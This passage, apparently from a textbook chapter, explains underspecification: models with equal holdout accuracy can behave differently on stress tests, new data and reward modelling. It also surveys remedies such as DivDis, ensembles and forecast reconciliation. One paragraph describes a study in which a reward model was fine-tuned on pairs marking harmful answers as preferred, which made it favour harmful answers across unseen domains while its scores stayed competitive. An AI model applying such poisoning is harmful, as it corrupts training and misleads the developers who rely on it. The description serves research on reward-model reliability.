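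When Qin and colleagues trained networks on questions alone, changing the seed never produced a good model. All 50 runs failed to learn the hierarchical rule. Networks with the same architecture learned it when the training data also included statements with a clause in the middle, and they also scored 100 per cent on the holdout questions. The Rashomon set therefore included models with the hierarchical rule. A developer who had trained only on questions and varied only the seed would have seen 50 perfect holdout scores and no evidence that such a model existed.

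## Equal holdout accuracy, different behaviour on new kinds of data

Models often do worse on new kinds of data than on the holdout set, and underdetermination is only one possible reason. Sometimes one kind of model does score higher on the holdout set but is unsuited to the intended use.

### Failing alike and failing differently

D'Amour and colleagues cite a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged to be cancerous, perhaps using information missing from the photographs, so the ink helped to predict the label. In use, the network would help make the diagnosis, before doctors had marked the lesion.

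Suppose a model that uses only the lesion is 90 per cent accurate on the holdout set, and one that also uses the ink is 94 per cent accurate. The ink model will score higher on a holdout test with a few thousand images, and adding more images from the same clinics will make that result more certain. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. The training data differ from the data in use in such a way that the most accurate model on the holdout set must rely on the wrong feature.

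Now suppose a model can reach 94 per cent accuracy from the lesion alone, and using the ink gives the same score. The pipeline is then underspecified, because it may return a model that uses the lesion, the ink or some mixture, and any of them will have a holdout score of 94 per cent.

A developer can look for the difference by retraining the model several times. If the failure is structural, all the retrained models should lose similar amounts of accuracy on unmarked lesions. If the pipeline is underspecified, some may lose a lot and others almost nothing. Avoiding the ink lowers the holdout score by four points in the structural case but doesn't lower it in the underspecified case.

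Real pipelines can have both problems, with a large average loss and a wide spread around it. A uniform loss is weaker evidence than a wide spread, because retrained models may share an inductive bias towards the ink even when the data don't require it.

### The retraining protocol

D'Amour and colleagues turned this idea into a protocol. They train the same pipeline several times, making a small change each time, usually to the random seed, and confirm that the models' holdout scores are nearly equal. Then they run stress tests, which measure behaviour that the holdout score does not. A stress test may compare accuracy between groups within the test set, measure accuracy on a different kind of data, or change one detail of an input and check whether the model's answer changes.

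The researchers compare the variation in the models' stress test scores with the variation in their holdout scores or with published differences between architectures. They also check whether the holdout score predicts the stress test score. If it does, the models were not really tied, and the developer could have used the holdout set to choose between them. Finally, they check whether the variation is systematic, since a small stress test produces differences by chance.

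The protocol can reveal underspecification but can't rule it out, because varying only the seed has limits and a stress test covers only the behaviour its designers thought of.

### Corrupted and unusual photographs

This study included the 50 ResNet-50 networks from the section on random seeds, whose ImageNet accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.11 points. D'Amour and colleagues tested them on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet test images with artificial corruptions, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. They also tested the 30 larger networks that started from one pretrained model. The table gives average accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations between runs in brackets.

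| Test images | 50 ResNet-50 networks | 30 larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Pixelation greatly lowered the accuracy of all 50 ResNet-50 networks, but by different amounts. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 2.4 points, about 22 times as large as on ordinary images. Chance can't explain this spread, because with 50,000 test images and independent errors it would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst networks were probably about 11 points apart.

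ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of which networks would perform well on corrupted images. For every corruption reported, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation included zero, though a sample of only 50 networks can't rule out a modest correlation.

The networks had nearly the same average accuracy on ObjectNet, but they often gave different answers for the same image. Two ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 51 per cent of ObjectNet images, compared with 16 per cent of ImageNet images. Some of that increase comes from the choice of classes. The networks disagreed on 24.5 per cent of ImageNet images from the 113 classes that ObjectNet also contains, which is a fairer baseline. Since the networks got about three quarters of the ObjectNet images wrong, many of the disagreements were probably between two wrong answers. The larger networks disagreed less, on 9 per cent of ImageNet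 images from the shared classes and 25 per cent of ObjectNet images, but their rate also more than doubled.

### Medical models

The same study trained ten models, differing only in their random initialization for fine-tuning, to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and the stress test used a fifth. The researchers scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk score to a randomly chosen diseased eye than to a randomly chosen healthy one.

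The AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. Some extra variation was inevitable because the new camera had only 287 photographs, compared with 3,712 in the standard set. After allowing for this, the researchers still found more variation on the new camera (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). In two models they compared in detail, the predicted risks matched the actual frequency of disease about equally well for the four familiar cameras, but deviated from it in clearly different ways for the new one. A doctor using the new camera would therefore have to interpret the same predicted risk differently depending on the model's random seed.

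The evidence about skin type is much weaker. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to classify skin conditions and compared their accuracy across skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Accuracy seemed to vary more between models on types II and IV than on the whole test set. To check whether small samples could explain this, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the skin-type labels and measured the variation again. The p-values were 0.29 for type II (437 images), 0.54 for type III, 0.03 for type IV (798 images) and 0.42 for type V. In four independent tests, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower is about 11 per cent even if skin type makes no difference. The researchers call the result exploratory, and more images would be needed to confirm it.

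A model for predicting acute kidney injury gives clearer evidence that the training data did not require reliance on a doubtful feature. It used the health records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Hospitals do most routine blood tests in the morning, and clinicians order extra tests for patients they are worried about, so the time of a test helps predict risk. But this relationship depends on hospital routine, which may change or differ elsewhere. The researchers trained 15 versions of the model, using five random seeds for each of three network types. When they shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, performance fell and varied more between versions. In two versions that differed only in their seed, the decisions that changed were mostly for different patients or at different times.

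In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time of day did just as well on the holdout set. The original versions therefore did not need to rely on the time of day to reach that accuracy, whereas in a structural failure they would have needed to.

### Gender stereotypes in language models

D'Amour and colleagues also pretrained BERT five times with different seeds. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model 20 times for each task, which gave 100 models per task.

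One task was to score how similar two sentences are. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. To test for stereotypes, the researchers had each model score the similarity of "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". The difference between the two scores shows which gender the model associates with doctors. The researchers repeated this for many professions. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the share of women in each profession in the United States ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the seeds.

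In a second task, the models predicted which person a pronoun referred to. All 100 were between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent accurate, but the same kind of gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of system, so changing only the seed produced about as much variation as changing the system.

More accurate models did not reliably show stronger or weaker stereotypes. The rank correlation between accuracy and gender correlation was 0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for pronouns, and both confidence intervals reached zero. A developer could therefore pick a less stereotyped model without losing accuracy, but not one free of stereotypes, because even the lowest gender correlations were well above zero. The pretraining seed also affected how strong the stereotypes were, particularly for pronouns, so someone who only fine-tunes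 a published model inherits part of the result from its pretraining.

### One hundred BERT runs

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large collection of human-labelled sentence pairs, to decide whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the training examples.

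Every run scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the 9,815 holdout pairs. On average, two runs agreed on 93.1 per cent of the pairs. With that much agreement, chance alone would spread the scores of 100 equally accurate runs over about 0.9 points, only slightly less than the actual range of 1.2 points.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This assumption is often right on MNLI, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on pairs like this one, with subject and object swapped, ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent across the runs, where guessing would give 50. The table shows five types of pair on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

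| Type of pair | Example of a false implication | Lowest run | Highest run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject and object | "The nurse thanked the pilot", so "The pilot thanked the nurse" | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | "The nurse near the pilot saw the guards", so "The guards saw the pilot" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | "The guards saw the nurse who the pilot thanked", so "The nurse saw the pilot" | 9% | 67% | 33% |
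| Two objects | "The guards saw the nurse and the pilot", so "The nurse saw the pilot" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | "The nurse was thanked by the pilot", so "The nurse thanked the pilot" | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The runs failed differently on the first four types but in the same way on the last, passives. All 100 runs started from the same pretrained BERT, which may be the source of that shared weakness, so the result doesn't prove that training on MNLI necessarily produces the shortcut.

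McCoy and colleagues attribute the variation to the many low points of the error surface, and a later analysis of the runs supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues (2022) grouped the runs by whether a path of low loss connected their weights. The groups essentially matched those based on HANS scores. Runs that used grammar were in one region, and runs that relied on the shortcut were in another.

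D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT and their five pretraining seeds. The 100 models scored between 83.4 and 84.4 per cent on MNLI. MNLI accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.07 with HANS accuracy and 0.40 to 0.43 with accuracy on sentences with spelling errors, so holdout accuracy predicted some kinds of robustness. But scores on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated with one another. A developer who picks the run with the best HANS score can't assume that it will also handle numbers or negation well.

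### Rankings that survive a change of test set

The best evidence against a general distrust of holdout scores comes from comparisons of many different models. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures as closely as they could, down to the source of the photographs and the instructions for labelling them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The order of the models hardly changed. For ImageNet, the new accuracy was close to

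new accuracy = 1.11 · old accuracy − 20.2

with both accuracies in per cent. Each point gained on the old test set was worth slightly more than a point on the new one. Hardt's comparison of ImageNet with ImageNot, described earlier, found the same stability on much less similar data.

The ranking was less stable among models with nearly equal scores. The ImageNet leader, at 82.9 per cent, dropped to third on the new images, while a model at 82.5 per cent rose from fourth to first. Both scored 72.2 per cent on the new set after rounding. With 10,000 new images, each score had a margin of error of about 0.9 points, so neither ranking is reliable.

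*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models and several kinds of new data. It used a probit scale, which expresses an accuracy as a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. On this scale, the models' accuracies on old and new data usually lay close to a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a reproduction of its test set, the line accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.997). For satellite photographs from later years, R² was 0.984.

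Neural networks, nearest-neighbour methods and other older techniques fell on the same line relating holdout accuracy to accuracy on the new data. More data, longer training or different settings moved a model along this line but not off it. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) studies a similar line for how often pairs of models agree, which a developer can measure without labels. If such a line holds for a developer's problem, she has good reason to expect a model with 85 per cent holdout accuracy to do better on the new data than one with 75 per cent.

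### When a straight line is likely

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple theoretical case. Two classes form bell-shaped clouds of points on opposite sides of zero, and each model separates them with a flat boundary. In the new data, the distance between the clouds changes by a factor α, their width changes by a factor γ, and their centres also move a little in some random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one direction that matters to any given classifier, so this last movement has little effect. With Φ⁻¹ for the probit scale,

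Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

If α/γ is 0.7, models with 90, 95 and 99 per cent accuracy on the old data get about 82, 88 and 95 per cent on the new data. Models with equal accuracy on the old data also have nearly equal accuracy on the new data.

The argument holds only if the shift is unrelated to the models. If the centres move in a direction that one classifier uses and another ignores, the two classifiers' accuracies can diverge. For example, if the shift favoured one 95 per cent model by 0.3 units on the probit scale and hurt another by the same amount, their accuracies would be about 93 and 80 per cent. D'Amour and colleagues analysed an extreme case, using simple networks with random first layers and indistinguishable holdout errors. They designed a small shift specifically against one network. Its error roughly tripled, while the error of an independently drawn network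 barely changed.

An ordinary change in the data, such as a new camera or a different staining method, may affect a feature that some models use and others don't, even though nobody designed the change to defeat a particular model.

### Why the trend can disappear among tied models

A near-perfect line across thousands of models is compatible with almost no relationship among tied ones, because the strength of a correlation depends on how much the models differ to begin with. Suppose that a model's accuracy on new data is its holdout accuracy minus 10 points, plus a deviation of its own that is unrelated to the holdout accuracy. Let σ_x be the standard deviation of holdout accuracy among the models and σ_e that of the deviations. Then

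R² = σ_x²/(σ_x² + σ_e²)

If σ_e is always 1 point, the result depends entirely on which models are in the comparison:

| Models compared | σ_x | σ_e | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many architectures, old and new | 10 points | 1 point | 0.99 |
| One architecture with various settings | 1 point | 1 point | 0.50 |
| One pipeline with various seeds | 0.1 points | 1 point | 0.01 |

The same rule relates holdout accuracy to accuracy on the new data in every row. In the last row, the holdout scores differ too little to be useful for predicting accuracy on the new data. Sampling error in the scores would weaken the relationship further.

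The high R² that Miller and colleagues report is therefore compatible with the weak correlations that D'Amour and colleagues found. σ_e depends on how the data change. It is small on careful reproductions of a test set, so tied models will have about the same accuracy there. On some other data it is very large. Miller and colleagues report that models for detecting tumours in Camelyon17, a collection of breast cancer tissue images, all had 95 per cent accuracy on images from the original hospitals. At a new hospital, which used different stains and imaging methods, their accuracy ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing between two answers, to 95 per cent.

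The variation remained when they averaged ten training runs for each type of model, so the random seed was not the only cause. Strong data augmentation reduced the variation considerably but did not eliminate it. They found a weak trend on CIFAR-10 images with random noise (R² = 0.44), but R² rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, as their theory predicts.

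Even where accuracy on new data follows a linear trend with holdout accuracy, the trend describes only average accuracy. The ResNet-50 networks had almost equal scores on ObjectNet but gave conflicting predictions on half the images.

### When a better holdout score means worse results elsewhere

Higher holdout accuracy can also go with lower accuracy on new kinds of data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this on Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They retrained only the last layer of ten networks that other researchers had trained with different seeds, using ten seeds for each network and one to ten epochs. The retraining seed made little difference, but for nearly all ten networks, longer retraining slightly raised holdout accuracy and lowered accuracy at the new hospital.

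Because the holdout accuracies covered a very narrow range, the researchers also produced more varied models. They trained 24 versions of the last layer at once, penalizing them for relying on the same features. As holdout accuracy increased across these models, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell.

According to Teney and colleagues, earlier studies missed the pattern because they sampled too few kinds of model. When the researchers plotted only the models retrained for ten epochs, with all ten networks on one graph, the falling trends disappeared. The models formed a vertical line, with the same holdout accuracy but different accuracies at the new hospital. Such a line normally indicates underspecification, but here it also hid a structural conflict.

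The clearest Camelyon17 results come from deliberately varied models that few developers would produce. However, Teney and colleagues also tested five other datasets with standard training methods, and on four of them found inverse relationships, of differing strength, between holdout accuracy and accuracy on new kinds of data. On one dataset, of bird photographs whose backgrounds could mislead a model, the epoch with the best holdout accuracy was often not the best epoch for the new data. A developer who chose the model with the highest holdout accuracy would therefore often miss the one that performed best on the new data.

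*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong training labels and irrelevant features together can be enough to reverse the usual trend, in which models with higher holdout accuracy are also more accurate on new kinds of data. A model that fits wrong labels has to use features unrelated to the true answer. These features may do little harm on data similar to the training data but cause many errors on data where they vary differently. The paper also proves a lower bound on the resulting error for a linear model.

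Two papers examine how well classifiers detect inputs unlike anything in their training data, an ability that could let a hospital's system pass strange images to a doctor. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 models trained in different ways. Up to the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50, 76.2 per cent, more accurate models tended to be better at detection (rank correlation 0.38). This partly reflects one unusual method, since many of the less accurate models had been trained against deliberately misleading images. Above that level, the correlation was very slightly negative (−0.08). *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) examined methods for learning from data with wrong labels. With noise in half of the training labels, several methods had similar accuracy but differed widely in detection. These results do not concern accuracy on new data, but they give developers another reason not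 to treat models with equal holdout scores as interchangeable.

### Reward models with the same accuracy

Developers of language models face the problem in an additional form, because they use some models to train others. A reward model gives a score to each answer that a language model might produce. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where people have marked the one they prefer. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two answers, the model's estimated probability that people prefer the second is

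p = 1/(1 + e^(r₁ − r₂))

A reward model's holdout accuracy is the share of new answer pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. A language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, and these may be unlike any in the preference data.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether equally accurate reward models agree on such answers. They pretrained a T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion weights, and fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task at each size. On holdout pairs, the largest reward models averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy for summaries of online posts and 69.2 per cent for helpful answers, with standard deviations of only 0.8 and 0.6 points.

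The researchers then used the reward models to pick the best of several answers. With 16 candidates, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different answers more than half the time. This was true at every model size, for both summaries and helpful answers.

Choosing the top-scoring answer also favours answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an unrelated error, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The best of 16 scores is then about 2.5 above average, but that answer's true quality is only about 1.25 above average. A second reward model with unrelated errors would score the same answer about 1.25 above average. If the second model shared half of the first model's error variance, it would score the answer about 1.9 above average and so hide part of the overestimate.

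Eisenstein and colleagues found that each reward model's choices got their highest scores from that model, somewhat lower scores from models from the same pretraining run, and still lower scores from models from other pretraining runs. The gap remained in the larger models. Fine-tuning the same pretrained model again with a new seed is therefore a poor way to check a reward model, because the copies share many of its errors.

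When the researchers used a reward model to train a language model to write summaries, reward models' rankings of its outputs diverged further as training went on, especially between reward models from different pretraining runs. The rankings diverged faster when the language model was freer to move away from its starting behaviour. The language model had adapted to the particular reward model used to train it, and another reward model with the same holdout accuracy would have led to a different result.

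Most or all of the reward models shared some failures. In the experiment on helpful answers, about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists, so the data gave no obvious reason to favour them. After training, lists made up about half of the outputs with three of the five reward models, and with the average of all five scores. In the summary experiment, people had slightly preferred longer summaries, and training exaggerated this preference, making the outputs about twice as long. Comparing equally accurate reward models would not have exposed these problems, because the models scored the bad outputs similarly.

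These T5 models are small and old by current standards, but *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) still describes the general problem as open. Its review of earlier work reports that high accuracy on similar preference data does not guarantee good results in training, and that combining reward models reduces but does not eliminate their blind spots.

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama-based reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single subject area, with the harmful answer marked as the better one. Before fine-tuning, the model never scored the harmful answer higher in the tests. Afterwards, it did so in 86 to 97 per cent of pairs from seven subject areas not in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on harmless pairs did not have this effect.

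The researchers changed the training data on purpose, so this is not a case of runs of one pipeline getting equal scores. The altered model's overall score also fell by up to 5.5 points. A developer who still had the original could probably detect a loss of that size with a few hundred test examples, but without the original, they might not notice anything wrong. The altered model still scored higher overall than an unaltered reward model based on Qwen, another language model, so a developer choosing between the two by score would have picked the one that preferred harmful advice.

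## Methods for choosing among equally accurate models

A developer whose models tie on the holdout set can look for evidence of which is better, combine their predictions, use their disagreements to correct them, or choose by a standard other than accuracy. All of these methods can produce a single prediction for each input, but only some make that prediction more likely to be right.

### Labelling the disagreements

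If two models give the same answer to an input, labelling it doesn't help show which model is more accurate. A developer comparing two finished models can therefore run both on a large pool of unlabelled inputs and pay for labels only where their answers differ. In the earlier example, detecting a gap of 0.2 points between models that disagreed on 8 per cent of inputs required labels for 157,000 randomly chosen inputs. The models would disagree on only about 12,500 of those, and labelling just these gives the same result.

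With yes-or-no labels, exactly one model is right on each disagreement. If two models disagree on 8 per cent of inputs and model A is 0.2 percentage points more accurate than model B, A alone is right on 4.1 per cent of inputs and B alone on 3.9 per cent. A is therefore right in 51.25 per cent of the disagreements, and it takes about 12,500 disagreements to distinguish that rate reliably from 50 per cent.

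She still needs 157,000 unlabelled inputs and has to run both models on all of them. The labels also don't show how accurate either model is, because she hasn't checked the inputs on which they agree. She saves fewer labels as she compares more models. The ten models from earlier each made their errors on a different tenth of cases, so on every input at least two of them disagree, and she would have to label everything.

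Labelling the inputs on which two models disagree is far more powerful when those inputs come from the place where the model will be used. Suppose model A is 95 per cent accurate at a new hospital and model B is 80 per cent accurate, with B alone right on 1 per cent of images. A alone is then right on 16 per cent, so A is right in about 94 per cent of the disagreements. With five labelled disagreements, A would be right more often than B over 99 per cent of the time.

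Sometimes the labels can't be obtained. A bank, for example, can't observe whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid their loans. If the two models are equally accurate on the inputs that matter to the model's user, collecting more labels won't show that either one is better.

### Stress tests for the intended use

To design a stress test, a developer has to specify what might differ between the holdout data and actual use. For the kidney injury model, that was the time of day when hospitals took blood. The test then gives each model a score for one behaviour, and she can use these scores to choose among models with equal holdout scores.

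D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks. A developer who expected pixelated images could have picked the network that did best on them and gained about 5 points of accuracy over a typical run, while losing at most half a point on ordinary images.

The model that does best on one stress test may do badly on another, as with the BERT runs, and the person choosing a model then has to judge how often each condition will occur in use. Stress tests also tend to be small. With the 287 photographs from the new retinal camera, the score of a model that is 90 per cent accurate has a standard error of 1.8 points. The selected model's score will also be too high on average, as it is with a holdout set, so she needs to keep some examples back for a final check.

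### Training models to disagree

Labels and stress tests can only help a developer choose among existing models. When Qin and colleagues trained 50 networks on questions alone, none learned the hierarchical rule, so no test could have found one that did. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) proposed DivDis, which trains models to differ and then uses a few new labels to pick one.

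Many chest X-rays of patients with pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, show a thin drain that doctors insert as treatment. A model can do well on such data by detecting the drain, but it will then do badly on patients who haven't been treated yet.

DivDis needs labelled training data and unlabelled inputs from the setting where the model will be used. It trains one network with several output layers, called heads, each of which acts as a separate model. The training loss has one term that penalizes each head's errors on the labelled data and another that penalizes statistical dependence between the heads' predictions on the unlabelled inputs. An optional third term penalizes heads that give every unlabelled input the same label.

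The method measures dependence by mutual information, which is how much one head's answer reveals about another's. Suppose that in the training photographs all cows stand on grass and all camels on sand, while in the unlabelled photographs each animal appears equally often on each background. A head that uses the animal and a head that uses the background agree on half of the unlabelled photographs, and their mutual information is zero. For two identical heads it is one bit. It is also one bit for two heads that always give opposite answers, because they use the same feature and one of them swaps the labels. A training rule that rewarded only disagreement would favour this pair, even though the second head uses no new feature.

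To choose a head, the developer labels the inputs on which the heads differ most and keeps the head that gets the most right. One photograph of a cow in the desert could be enough. She could instead label random inputs, which she can do in advance, but these two heads have a 6 per cent chance of agreeing on all of four random photographs. A third option, which needs no new labels, is for someone to look at which parts of the image each head relies on and reject the head that uses the background.

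Lee and colleagues estimate that each DivDis training step takes about twice the time and memory of an ordinary one. They tested it on tasks where a misleading feature matched the label perfectly in the training data. With four labels from the new data, DivDis did better than two methods that fine-tuned a model on 128 labels. This is plausible because choosing between two trained candidates requires much less information than learning the right rule. But each task had a known misleading feature, which suits a method that usually trains two heads.

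The researchers acknowledge that the heads won't diverge if only one kind of function can reach a low training loss. The independence requirement can also be wrong. If 90 per cent of cows in the unlabelled photographs stand on grass and 90 per cent of camels on sand, an animal head and a background head have a mutual information of about 0.53 bits, so training penalises the pair the developer wants.

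### Averages and votes

A developer without further evidence can keep several models and combine them, either by averaging their predicted probabilities or by taking a majority vote. With ten models, each prediction requires ten times as much computation as with one.

Averaging cancels errors that the models don't share. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part with variance s² and an independent part with variance t². The average of M models then has an expected squared error of

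s² + t²/M

If s² and t² are both 0.04, a single model's squared error is 0.08. Averaging ten models lowers it to 0.044, but no number of models can bring it below 0.04, the part of the error that all the models share. This is why averaging the scores of five reward models did not stop the language model from overusing lists.

An average is also just one more model. In the two-sensor example, averaging the three models from the table gives the weights (0.533, 0.233). These lie on the same line as before, so the average fits all the data perfectly, and it predicts 0.533 when the second sensor breaks. The data don't support that answer any better than 0.2 or 1.4. Averaging many runs with random starting weights centred on zero would approach (0.2, 0.4), the minimum-norm model, which removes the influence of the seed but not of the inductive bias. If the right answer is 1, that average is wrong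 by 0.8, and adding more runs doesn't fix it.

Small ensembles (groups of combined models) can also contradict one another. Suppose 60 per cent of a pipeline's runs would approve an applicant. Two single runs would disagree about her 48 per cent of the time, and two majority votes of five runs each would disagree 43 per cent of the time. The rate falls to 26 per cent with 25 runs per vote and 4 per cent with 101. If the runs split evenly, two votes disagree half the time, however many runs each includes. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) point out in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* that cost, speed and licensing often keep real ensembles small, so this conflict persists.

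Averaging can make explanations more consistent too. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (Ley, Tang and colleagues, 2023) trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the seed for the starting weights. Explanations of which features mattered for a prediction varied less between ensembles than between single networks, but plain averaging needed an impractically large number of networks. The researchers improved consistency without training more networks by averaging copies of each network with slight random noise added to the weights, or by averaging networks along paths of nearly constant loss between two trained ones. Combining both techniques gave up to five times the improvement of plain averaging with the same number of trained networks. All these networks came from one pipeline, so their explanations may agree because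 they share a bias.

### Abstaining when models conflict

An ensemble can also refer a case to a person when its members disagree. In the McNemar example, model A made 990 errors on 10,000 cases, and model B was right on 390 of those. If the developer uses A and refers every disagreement to an expert, the expert sees 800 cases, 390 that A got wrong and 410 that it got right. The other 600 errors go unchecked because both models made them.

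If the expert is always right, overall accuracy rises from 90.1 to 94 per cent, but the expert has to make 800 decisions, about half of them unnecessary.

Adding models catches more errors but also increases the number of cases referred. With the ten models above, referring every conflict would mean referring every case, even though the majority vote is always right. A developer can instead refer only cases with a narrow majority.

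Banerjee and colleagues combine the size of the majority with the stability of each member's prediction. To measure stability, they slightly alter the network's internal representation of an input several times and record how much the prediction moves. They refer a case to an expert if the members are nearly split or their predictions are unstable. In tests with language models, this let far fewer errors through than checking a single model did, with a moderate increase in referrals. On some datasets, fairly small ensembles behaved almost like a very large one. The calculation assumes that the expert labels every referred case correctly, and the researchers stress that models can agree and all be wrong.

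### Reconciling two probability forecasts

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, use conflicts between two models to find where at least one of them is wrong, rather than averaging their predictions. Their procedure takes two models that predict probabilities, a set of labelled examples that neither model trained on, and two tolerances, ε and α. ε is how far apart the two predictions for the same person may be, and α is the share of people for whom a larger gap is acceptable.

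Suppose two models predict whether borrowers will default. On 10,000 fresh examples, they differ by more than ε = 0.2 for 2,000 people and agree about everyone else:

| Who predicts the higher risk | People | Model 1 | Model 2 | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1,200 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Model 2 | 800 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The developer can compare each model's average prediction for a large group with the group's observed default rate. The comparison requires a group because a single borrower either defaults or doesn't, so nobody can observe her probability of default. Among the 1,200 people, Model 1's average prediction is 0.25 too high and Model 2's is 0.05 too low. Among the 800, Model 1's is exactly right and Model 2's is 0.30 too high.

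The procedure makes the correction that lowers the average squared error most. Subtracting 0.25 from Model 1's predictions for the 1,200 people lowers its average squared error by 0.12 × 0.25² = 0.0075, where 0.12 is the group's share of the examples. The models now predict 0.45 and 0.40 for that group, which is within the tolerance. Their predictions still differ by more than the tolerance for the other 800 people, or 8 per cent of the examples. If α is 5 per cent, the procedure then subtracts 0.30 from Model 2's predictions for those people, which lowers its average squared error by 0.08 × 0.30² = 0.0072. After this, the two models' predictions differ by at most 0.05 for everyone.

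Both models had the same squared error at the start, so a holdout score could not have distinguished between them. Each was wrong about a different group, and both improved after the corrections.

The same reasoning works for any two models. If Model 1's prediction is more than ε higher for every person in a group, the two average predictions differ by more than ε. The actual rate can't be within ε/2 of both, so at least one average is wrong by ε/2 or more. Let Δ be the actual rate minus the model's average prediction in the group. Adding Δ to a prediction f for a person with outcome y changes the squared error by

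(f + Δ − y)² − (f − y)² = Δ² − 2Δ(y − f)

The average of y − f in the group is Δ, so the group's average squared error changes by Δ² − 2Δ² = −Δ². The average squared error over the whole population falls by Δ² times the group's share.

If the models conflict on at least a share α of people, the larger of the two conflict groups contains at least α/2 of the population. Each correction therefore lowers one model's squared error by at least (α/2)·(ε/2)² = αε²/8. The procedure rounds its corrections, which reduces the guaranteed gain to αε²/16. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the process has to stop, at the latest after

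(B₁ + B₂) · 16/(αε²)

corrections, where B₁ and B₂ are the starting errors. If both are 0.2, with ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05, that is 3,200 corrections.

Roth and colleagues conclude that predictive multiplicity comes from restricting the model class. The four linear classifiers for XOR illustrate their point, since no linear classifier is more accurate. One is wrong only at (0, 0) and another only at (1, 1), and reconciling them makes both models perfect after two corrections. Some other pairs improve less. If one model is wrong at (0, 1) and the other at (1, 1), the first predicts 0 and the second predicts 1 at both points, so the procedure treats the two points as a single group. Half of that group is positive, and both models end up predicting about 0.5 there, which lowers their squared errors from 0.25 to about 0.125. However, none of the corrected models is still a linear classifier. Each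 consists of its original model plus a list of corrections, and applying it to a new person requires both original models to determine which corrections apply. A developer who chose a linear model so that people could understand it loses some of that benefit.

### What reconciliation cannot settle

The guarantee holds only for the distribution that the fresh examples came from. The two-sensor models agree on all inputs from the original source, so the same procedure would stop at once without resolving their disagreement about the broken sensor. Models can also still disagree on 1 per cent of the sampled population, and people like them might make up 40 per cent of the patients at a specialist clinic.

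Roth and colleagues emphasise that, even within the sampled population, the procedure guarantees only that the models agree, not that they are correct. They compare a world in which every day has a 50 per cent chance of rain with one in which someone chose the rainy days at random in advance. In the second world every day's probability is 0 or 1, but no record of the weather could distinguish the two worlds. And if both models are wrong in the same way about a group, they don't conflict there, so the procedure doesn't correct the error.

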